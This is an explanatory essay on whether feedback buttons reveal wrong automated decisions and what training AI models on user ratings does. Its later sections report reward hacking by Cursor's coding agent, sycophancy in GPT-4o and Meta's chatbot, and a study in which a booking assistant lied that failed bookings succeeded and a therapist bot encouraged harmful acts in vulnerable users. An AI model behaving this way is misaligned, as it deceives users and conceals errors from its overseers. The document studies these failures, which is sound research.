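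Extroverts and people who understood financial matters better were also more likely to call, while agreeable people were less likely to. If the same is true of feedback buttons, a company that uses ratings to tune its product will partly be following the preferences of its more outgoing and less agreeable users.

Insurance seems to matter too. Duffy and colleagues found that uninsured people were about half as likely to call as those with private insurance, though again with wide margins of error. But *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) looked at insured adults who did not challenge an unexpected bill even though they believed their insurance should have paid it or that there should have been no charge. Over half were not sure they had the right to challenge it.

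In England and Wales, the government's *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) asked 10,324 adults about everyday problems that the law might solve, such as debts, faulty goods and disputes with employers. Half had experienced at least one in the previous 18 months. Only 11% of them saw the problem as legal when it began, and 5% used a court, a tribunal or a related service such as an ombudsman. Most of the others took some other action, often looking for information online or asking friends.

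Cost put off poorer people more. Among all those who did not use a lawyer, 30% gave the expense as a reason, compared with 49% in the lowest-income households. Of those who had never considered going to court, 9% had not done so because they did not know it was possible. Ames and colleagues found this notably among people with less education, weaker English or poorer digital skills. A button could remove the expense, but only for people who use the website or app where it appears and can read the label.

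The survey is less informative about disability. People with long-term health conditions had more legal problems than others, as did single parents and people on means-tested benefits, but this does not show that they were less likely to act on a given problem. Similarly, in the American study of medical bills, people with three or more chronic conditions had a 32% chance of receiving a problem bill, compared with 13% for those with none. Sick and disabled people therefore have more to gain from a good way of objecting, even if they are no more likely than others to stay silent. Some also cannot object without help, such as the Robodebt recipients who were too unwell or distressed to answer their letters.

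Studies also disagree about whether poorer people have more problems or fewer. *Legal education and empowerment interventions*, research for the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), describes people of lower socio-economic status in England and Wales as less likely to report having had a legal problem, and even less likely to use legal services for it. Ames and colleagues, however, found higher rates of problems among people on means-tested benefits. The difference between the two groups may fully explain the conflicting results. But the government survey deliberately described its problems as everyday rather than legal, and people who don't think of an unfair refusal as a legal matter may report it only when asked that way. If so, some of the inequality arises at the naming stage, before anyone has decided whether to complain.

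Having someone to help may matter more than any of these characteristics. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises interviews with 44 people involved in housing assistance in the north-eastern United States and rural South India, including applicants, staff, lawyers and social workers. The researchers chose cases without algorithms to learn how people already challenge a refusal. Applicants needed an explanation, but it was not enough, because some were afraid to object, some did not know the law, and some could not present their case in a way that convinced officials.

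An intermediary, such as a lawyer or charity worker, made the difference by reassuring the applicant, helping to write the appeal, and making sure the agency answered. Many American applicants did not know whom to call. This was less of a problem in the Indian villages, where charity workers went door to door. Interviews cannot show how many people would have given up without help, but they explain why the same procedure can work for one person and be useless to another.

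### Do one-click channels narrow the gap?

Researchers who study administrative burden, the effort people must make to deal with an organisation, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Someone appealing a refusal has to find out how, fill in forms and collect documents, and cope with the worry. These burdens tend to fall hardest on people with little time, money or education. A feedback button nearly eliminates the compliance costs, so there is a good argument that it should help those people most.

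Writing about small claims courts, free legal services and similar reforms, Felstiner and colleagues suspected that inequality had much of its effect before anyone reached a court. If so, making it easier to bring a claim would mainly help people who had already recognized a problem and blamed someone for it.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 well-educated people and 100 less educated people. Sixty of the well-educated people notice the mistake, and half of those fill in the appeal form. Twenty of the less educated people notice, and a quarter of those fill in the form. The agency then replaces the form with a button so easy to use that everyone who has noticed a mistake presses it.

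| | Well-educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Notice the mistake | 60 | 20 |
| Object when there is a form | 30 | 5 |
| Object when there is a button | 60 | 20 |

Well-educated people were six times as likely as less educated people to object with the form and are three times as likely with the button, so the relative gap has halved. But the absolute gap has grown from 25 people to 40, and 80 of the less educated people still say nothing. The button has helped everyone who noticed, and most of them were in the group that was already doing better.

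To help the rest, the agency would have to help them notice that something was wrong. It could show the woman the monthly income it had used and ask whether the figure was right. Harvard CRCS describes a similar procedure in the United States, in which officials had to let housing applicants explain their circumstances before refusing them because of a criminal record. Publicity can also help. Felstiner and colleagues mention a Chicago woman who won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. When she described her case on television, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories.

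A button might have a small effect of this sort just by being there, because it suggests that the decision is open to question. None of the surveys described here tests that, or compares the people who use a one-click channel with those who would have used a form for the same decision. The Google study does not break its ratings down by type of user, and the European Commission's count of appeals against online platforms' decisions does not show who made them. An agency could find out by randomly offering some claimants a button and others a form, then comparing who responded by education, language and disability. It would also need to check a sample of decisions from both groups, because more objections are only an improvement if they come from people the agency has treated wrongly.

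Feedback buttons may serve older people and those with poor digital skills badly. In the English and Welsh survey, 64% of people thought online court services were an acceptable alternative to paper, but these groups were particularly likely to prefer the traditional route. An agency that introduced a button and closed its telephone line could easily silence some of the people who used to complain.

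### Counting the errors that nobody reports

A simple formula shows what all this silence does to the reports that an agency receives. Suppose an agency makes N decisions, of which a share e are wrong. Of the people affected by a wrong decision, a share n notice, and of those who notice, a share r report it. A share f of the people with correct decisions also report, perhaps because they dislike the result or have misunderstood it. Then:

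Justified reports = N × e × n × r

Unjustified reports = N × (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. Of the people who receive wrong decisions, 40% notice, and 10% of those who notice report the error. Another group of reports comes from 1% of the people who receive correct decisions. These numbers are invented, but none is unrealistic.

| Step | Calculation | People |
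|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 × 0.05 | 500 |
| Affected people who notice | 500 × 0.40 | 200 |
| Justified reports | 200 × 0.10 | 20 |
| Unjustified reports | 9,500 × 0.01 | 95 |
| All reports | 20 + 95 | 115 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody reports | 500 − 20 | 480 |

The agency receives 115 reports, of which about one in six is justified, and never hears about 96% of its mistakes. People with correct decisions are much less likely to report, but there are so many more of them that they still file most of the reports. Staff who read the reports might correctly conclude that most complaints are groundless, and then wrongly infer that the system is working well.

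Suppose the agency now adds a button that makes everyone twice as likely to report. The agency receives 40 justified reports and 190 unjustified ones. It has found 20 more mistakes, which matters a great deal to the people affected if someone reopens their cases. But the proportion of justified reports is the same, staff have twice as many reports to read, and 460 mistakes remain unreported.

Even a perfect button can only collect the mistakes people notice. If everyone who noticed a mistake reported it, and nobody else changed their behaviour, the agency would receive 200 justified reports and 95 unjustified ones. About two-thirds of the reports would be justified, a great improvement, but the 300 people who had not noticed the mistake in their case would still be missing. Only better notices and explanations, or checks that don't depend on complaints, could reach them.

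The number of reports is also a poor measure of how well a system is working. Suppose a second agency makes twice as many mistakes, 1,000 in 10,000 decisions, but explains its decisions so badly that only 20% of the people affected notice. If 10% of those people report the mistake, the agency receives 20 justified reports, the same number as the first agency. It receives fewer unjustified reports, 90, because it has made fewer correct decisions for people to object to. With 110 reports to the first agency's 115, it would appear to be doing slightly better. An agency can correct for under-reporting only if it has an independent estimate of how many people notice and report mistakes.

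## Do bad ratings pick out wrong decisions?

Even if an agency got every claimant to rate every decision, the ratings would help it find mistakes only if people with wrong decisions were more likely to press thumbs-down than people with right ones. This is usually true when the mistake is visible and unwelcome, as when a chatbot ignores the question, but often not when it is hidden, pleasant, or slow to cause harm.

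### Four combinations

A decision can be right or wrong, and the person it concerns can be satisfied or dissatisfied. At the invented housing benefit agency, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | A man on a low income gets the amount the rules allow him. | The agency refuses a man whose regular salary is well over the limit. |
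| Wrong decision | The agency pays a woman too much because its system missed her second job. | The agency refuses the woman whose back pay its system took for monthly income. |

If everyone were in the top-left or bottom-right box, the agency could reopen every decision with a thumbs-down. But the man with the regular salary lost the same benefit as the woman with the back pay, and he is just as likely to press the button. He may think the income limit is unfair, and he may be right, but staff who reopened his claim would have to refuse it again.

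The woman with the second job has no reason to complain and may not know about the mistake. If the agency discovers it a year later and demands the money back, she will be angry, but her thumbs-up will still be on record. Other satisfied people have lost out without knowing it. A mother might get too little because the system left out one of her children. If her letter gives only a total, she may not notice the error and may press thumbs-up because she is relieved to get anything.

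People also rate a chatbot's answer before they act on it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man he has three months to appeal when he has only one. The answer is clear and friendly, so he rates it well. He learns of the error only after he has missed the deadline, and few people would return to an old conversation to change a rating.

Even people who notice a fault may not use the thumbs buttons to report it. When Frik and colleagues tested eBay users, some looked elsewhere if a problem seemed technical or serious, so a company's thumbs-down ratings may underrepresent serious faults relative to minor ones.

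A simple ratio captures how much an agency can learn from a bad rating:

L = P(bad rating | wrong decision) ÷ P(bad rating | right decision)

L is the probability that someone with a wrong decision gives it a bad rating, divided by the same probability for someone with a right decision. If one decision in 20 is wrong, the odds that a given decision is wrong are 1 to 19. After a bad rating, they become L to 19. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, L was 4, so the odds were 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. If L is 1, the rating is useless for finding mistakes. If L is below 1, a decision with a bad rating is less likely than average to be wrong.

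### Half a million rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used a Claude model to flag conversations with a moderate or severe risk of one of three harms. The user might come to believe something false, for instance because Claude agreed that spies were following her. She might let Claude make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner was abusive. Or she might hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by sending messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

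For all three risks, the flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the difference is not only due to people giving relationship chats higher ratings than coding chats.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that conflicted with those values. A separate sample of conversations helps to explain the difference. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude often regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

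People seem to give bad ratings for the harms they recognise. Someone who loses a friend over a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory thinks she has learned the truth. She sees no reason to complain because she has not recognised the harm, a step that Felstiner and colleagues call "naming".

This inference is partly circular for the harmful actions. The researchers detected many of them through users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give high ratings. The finding about false beliefs avoids this problem but has others. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked Claude's help with a letter and ignored its flattery. Nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a franker answer even higher. The automatic classification was also rough. More than 95% of its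 labels were within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels, and a difference of one could decide whether a conversation was flagged.

Even so, if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, approval should have been below average. An engineer looking for risky conversations would find a smaller proportion of them among those rated thumbs-down than in a random sample of rated conversations. The consequences are worse if a company also trains its model on the ratings.

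### Faults that users can see

Ratings work much better for ordinary failures of conversation. In 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each message. Paid crowdworkers then judged a random sample of the rated messages, and agreed with 79% of the users' dislikes and 70% of their likes (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

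Three crowdworkers judged each message, and a single dislike counted as a dislike, which made agreement with a user's dislike more likely. If each crowdworker had a one-in-five chance of disliking a good message and judged independently, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of the three disliked it. But the same rule applied to messages that users had liked, and the crowdworkers disliked only 30% of those, so users were clearly distinguishing better messages from worse ones.

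In the version of the chatbot that the crowdworkers assessed, users liked 3.4% of messages and disliked 3.2%. Given these shares and the agreement rates, users had given a thumbs-down to about 71% of the rated messages that crowdworkers thought bad and 22% of those they thought good. L was therefore roughly 3, at least among rated messages.

Users and crowdworkers agreed less about what was wrong. Crowdworkers attributed 73% of the bad messages to the chatbot going off topic and 27% to nonsense or error, while users attributed 47% of their dislikes to going off topic and 40% to nonsense or error. The crowdworkers also had no special knowledge, so a fluent false statement could have fooled them as easily as it fooled the users. Their agreement with users is good evidence that ratings pick out messages that look bad, but much weaker evidence that they pick out false ones.

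A typed comment can be more precise than a rating. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied the remarks people make during ordinary chatbot conversations, such as telling the chatbot it has misunderstood. Two AI models revised 1,000 answers, once with the user's comment and once without it, and a third model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's point. The larger model succeeded 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it, and the smaller model 53% and 26%. Users had often noticed something the models could not find on their own.

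Automatic checks may overlook the same faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked an AI judge to choose the better answer in cases where only the revision made with the comment had solved the problem. It chose correctly in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A company that replaced its users' comments with an AI reviewer would lose useful information.

However, the researchers first discarded the comments that expressed a personal preference, which were just over half of those collected. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned that it had to be vegan. In real conversations, the AI judge and a human also agreed only weakly about whether revisions had solved the problems. They agreed much more in a controlled test, in which an AI model planted errors in good answers. Comments helped in that test too, but the same model wrote them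 and had exact information about the errors, which real users often lack.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account, describing such comments as noisy material to learn from. In its data, requests that led users to praise a chatbot were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, so some users may have been praising the chatbot for complying. The real feedback in both studies was typed, but some of the invented comments in the controlled test conveyed only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down does.

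### Antibiotics and patient satisfaction

Doctors, like benefit officials, sometimes have to refuse what people want. Antibiotics do not help with the viral infections that cause most coughs and colds, but many patients hope for them. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47,695 video appointments that American adults had rated from one to five stars. All the patients had an upper respiratory infection or bronchitis, and the researchers excluded anyone with another condition that might have justified antibiotics.

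| What the clinician prescribed | Rated appointments | One-star ratings | Share with one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic, which the patient did not need | 7,074 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Another medicine | 29,654 | 121 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 10,967 | 265 | 2.4% |

A manager who investigated all 396 one-star appointments would find 10 of the 7,074 unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. If she picked 396 appointments at random, she would find about 59. L is about 0.15 for this mistake, so a one-star rating is evidence that the clinician did not make it.

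Kambam and colleagues doubt that the differences in ratings matter much, because at least 92% of patients in every group gave five stars. That should reassure a clinician who worries that refusing antibiotics will ruin her average, but it does not help a manager looking for mistakes among the few bad ratings. Some of those one-star appointments may have involved other faults, such as rudeness.

Researchers disagree more about whether satisfied patients are healthier in the long run. The best-known study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), used national survey data on 51,946 American adults. Patients rated their health care and answered questions about how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and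 had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. In a subgroup of 36,428 people followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that have risks and little benefit. Another is that very sick people depend more on their doctors, appreciate them more, and die sooner. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for illness and previous use of health care. They also repeated the analysis without patients who had both poor health and three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in mortality grew to 44%. But the study was observational, and a survey can miss much about how ill someone is. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why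 the result might be spurious.

By contrast, *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, includes a study by Boulding and colleagues in which patients satisfied with their hospital care and discharge were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies. Seven consistently linked better experience with greater safety, six found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with greater safety.

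There is only weak evidence that specific questions work better than general measures of satisfaction. All six studies that found no link used general measures, but so did five of the seven clearly positive studies. Patients probably do notice some things that bear on their safety, such as whether staff explain their medicines. A modest link of this kind could help to compare hospitals, but it would not show whether a particular unhappy patient had received the wrong treatment.

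### Student ratings

Universities have used student ratings to judge teachers for decades, and researchers still dispute whether better-rated teachers teach more. They usually study large courses in which several teachers prepare different groups of students for the same exam, and check whether the better-rated teachers' groups get higher marks. *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43, which is fairly strong. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined this evidence and concluded that small studies had inflated the figure, since large studies found little or no correlation.

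*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses better data than most studies, because the US Air Force Academy assigns students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get good ratings, but the students of highly rated teachers tended to do worse in the later courses that built on it. When students rated their teachers, they had a fair idea of how the current course was going but could not know how well it had prepared them for the next one.

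Students can also misjudge how much they have just learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues taught Harvard physics students the same material through either a polished lecture or group problem-solving. The students who solved problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less, perhaps because the effort made them more aware of their difficulties. Defenders of student ratings reasonably reply that an exam does not measure everything a good teacher does, and that students are well placed to report that a teacher was late or incomprehensible. Students can see these faults directly, as users can see that a chatbot's reply is off topic.

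### Michigan's fraud findings

Some decisions, such as findings of fraud, displease almost everyone who receives them, whether or not they are right. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, often without human involvement, to find that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

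The agency measured the scale of the error by reviewing past case files. It first reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. A wider review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part.

Suppose every accusation had come with a thumbs-down button and everyone accused had pressed it, whether or not they had committed fraud. Approval would have been close to zero with 85% of the accusations wrong, and also with only 5% wrong. L would have been about 1, so the agency could not have used the ratings to tell the innocent from the guilty.

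Many of the accused would not have seen a feedback button in their online accounts. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit over the system, alleged that the agency sent its questionnaires to accounts that many people no longer used. People who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default.

Reviewing files avoids both problems, because staff check each accusation against the evidence and can include people who never objected. The agency could have discovered that something was badly wrong by reading a random sample of 200 files instead of tens of thousands. With an error rate of 85%, that sample would have given an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points.

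### Can explanations help people spot mistakes?

If people often cannot see that a decision is wrong, explaining it to them may not be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common methods of explaining an AI model's decisions and proved that none of them is enough to establish that a particular decision is wrong, even for a person with sound instincts about how the decision should work.

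A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that another €20 of monthly income would have been enough. She may think that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the slightly richer applicant rather than refusing her.

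Another method, LIME, estimates how each fact about an applicant raises or lowers the model's prediction in cases close to hers. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, she has reason to suspect a fault. But the fault may affect only other applicants with similar files, or be too small to change her result. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such explanations can reveal an error somewhere near a person's case, which justifies a closer look but not overturning the decision.

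Comparing models can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whether or not she ought to get the loan, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong in her case. This assumes that the facts on her file are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. She could not run the comparison herself, so the lender would have to run it and tell her the result.

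These proofs concern what a careful reader could conclude, but many people misread explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how people interpreted several common kinds of explanation. Seven participants assumed that the facts in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most to the original prediction, which does not follow. Some also assumed that a pattern in one applicant's explanation would hold for other applicants.

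Explanations can also make people trust a mistaken AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was correct. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system helped people report illegal online content and identify the relevant legal provision. Their accuracy fell substantially when the AI was wrong, but it fell less with an "evaluative" design, which helps people weigh the evidence for different answers, than with conventional explanations. The extra thought slowed people down even when the AI made no mistake, with a median decision time of 236 seconds compared with 204 for conventional explanations.

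Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people used an AI system to help identify deceptive texts, and finds that all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. But one kind just highlighted random words, so at least some of the improvement must have come from something other than insight into the model. The participants were also judging someone else's text, so they had no loan or benefit of their own at stake.

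The woman with the back pay needs something simpler than any of these methods. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the personal information behind a decision and test the system with different values. If she could see the income on her file, replace it with her usual monthly pay and see the refusal change to an award, she would have good reason to think the decision was wrong.

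## What happens to an AI system that is trained on ratings?

When a company trains a model on ratings, each thumbs-down makes similar answers a little less likely in future, for every user. This often improves the model, but it also pushes the model towards whatever earns better ratings. People give better ratings when a system makes fewer errors, but also when its errors are hard to see or its tone is pleasant.

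### How a thumbs-down becomes a reward signal

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In the third stage, developers use people's judgements of its answers to adjust how it behaves. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

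In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the favourite. If A scores one point more than B, its chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training uses the scores as the reward signal to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise its score may stop writing grammatical sentences.

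Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not fit this method because each one judges a single answer without comparing it to another. One solution is to train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up. Another is to skip the reward model and use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for answers labeled individually as good or bad.

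KTO looks at how likely the model was to give the rated answer before training (p_old) and how likely it is now (p_new). With its adjustable constants at their simplest values, it calculates:

v = p_new ÷ (p_new + p_old)

Training is meant to raise v for answers with a thumbs-up and lower it for answers with a thumbs-down. At the start, v is one half, and it falls to one third if training makes a disliked answer half as likely as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers can use thumbs data directly in this way and can make a thumbs-down count for more than a thumbs-up.

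Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, which learns from single labels, matched or beat a leading method that needs pairs, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they made the single labels by splitting up existing pairs. The result shows that a model can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but not that real users' ratings are good labels.

Neither method checks whether the answer was correct. The woman in the housing benefit case gave a thumbs-down to an accurate message, and training on her rating would make similar messages less likely. The chatbot might start to include the income figure the agency used, which would help the next claimant find a mistake. It might equally give the same reason more gently or more vaguely.

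### What companies say about using ratings

OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave, according to its blog post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (spring 2025). Ratings are one of many reward signals, according to a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Other signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow the company's published rules for its models. Neither post gives the weight of each signal.

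Anthropic may train models on the conversations that people rate. Sharma and colleagues write that AI training now also relies on synthetic data, such as examples that a model generates from a written constitution. They say human feedback is still central, but they do not distinguish users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the judgements of paid workers.

Two other companies have published more detail. Meta trained versions of its chatbot on the heart reactions that users gave the chatbot's messages. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its coding agent on how programmers respond to the agent's work, and can release a new version every five hours.

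### Three ways to get fewer bad ratings

Suppose the housing benefit agency's AI system both decides claims and writes the decision letters, and the agency trains it to get fewer bad ratings. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 500 were wrong, 40% of the people affected noticed, and 20 reported the error.

Training could reduce the 20 justified reports to 5 in three ways. The system could make a quarter as many errors. It could write letters that make errors harder to notice, so that only 10% of the people affected see them. Or it could write such warm and apologetic letters that everyone becomes a quarter as likely to report.

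| | Wrong decisions | Justified reports | Unjustified reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Fewer errors | 125 | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Errors harder to notice | 500 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| People less inclined to report | 500 | 5 | 24 | 29 |

A manager who counted only the justified reports would see the same improvement in all three cases, although the system still makes 500 errors in two of them. Counting all reports is even more misleading, because the system that makes fewer errors gets the worst score. Most reports come from people who received correct decisions, so a soothing letter prevents many more reports than an accurate decision does. The size of the gap depends on these invented numbers, and it would shrink if more of the reports were justified.

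Tone is probably also easier to change than accuracy. The system can sound kinder just by using different words, but to stop misreading back pay, it would need information about when people earned their money, which may not be on file.

Training on user feedback both fixed and hid faults in Cursor's coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compared versions of the agent among real users. After the agent was trained, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, so their reactions are relatively good evidence of quality.

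But the agent also learned to avoid bad scores. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures no longer counted against it. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool and that each such trick works as a bug report. That is reasonable for faults that users can see, but the engineers caught the second trick by monitoring how often the agent edited code, which did not depend on anyone being dissatisfied.

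### What Meta's users rewarded

Meta's experiment is the clearest published test of what happens when a company trains a chatbot on real users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples to train a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they put on the predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed fixed. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

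| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the most weight on hearts therefore sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In one example, a user was typing gibberish, and it wished them a fantastic day and then said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

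Han and colleagues describe the 28% increase in their summary as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their detailed results show that the version that achieved it lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The 0.1 weight looks like a much better trade-off, and it supports the view that companies can use ratings safely if they use them sparingly.

Hearts record only approval, so this did not test the thumbs-down. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users seldom react warmly to them. Both faults are likely to affect models trained on other ratings too. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people have few ways to check an answer and may not be looking for a correct one.

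### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

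OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

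The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users like being flattered, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that counts their ratings. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

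The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, so feedback helped to reveal a fault it had probably helped to cause. The company does not say whether the warnings came from thumbs ratings or written complaints. Its first post thanked everyone who had "spoken up". If most of the warnings were written, the episode would be better evidence for reading complaints than for counting thumbs.

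All this comes from OpenAI's own early account, which reports no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second promise would have mattered most in this case, because the expert testers' doubts could then have stopped the update.

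### Simulated users and a lying booking assistant

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown that the problem could become much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained AI models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. After each batch of conversations, the researchers updated the model with a training method called KTO, then collected ratings on the new version and repeated the process.

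In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. If the assistant mentioned the error, they tended to rate it badly. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was claiming that bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

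Lying about a booking makes the error harder to notice until the user arrives at the airport. Discouraging the trip makes her less inclined to object, because she no longer wants the booking that failed. The assistant had no way to make the tool work, so training on ratings could improve its score only by changing what users believed or wanted.

In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic because many real people would value honest advice, so they repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. They described these users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone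 else sensible advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the explicit statement that the vulnerable users were gullible.

Out of 1,000 users, 980 would get good advice and 20 would get harmful advice that they liked. All 1,000 might press thumbs-up, so nobody looking at the ratings would see a problem. Even a survey of satisfied users would reach mostly people who had received good advice.

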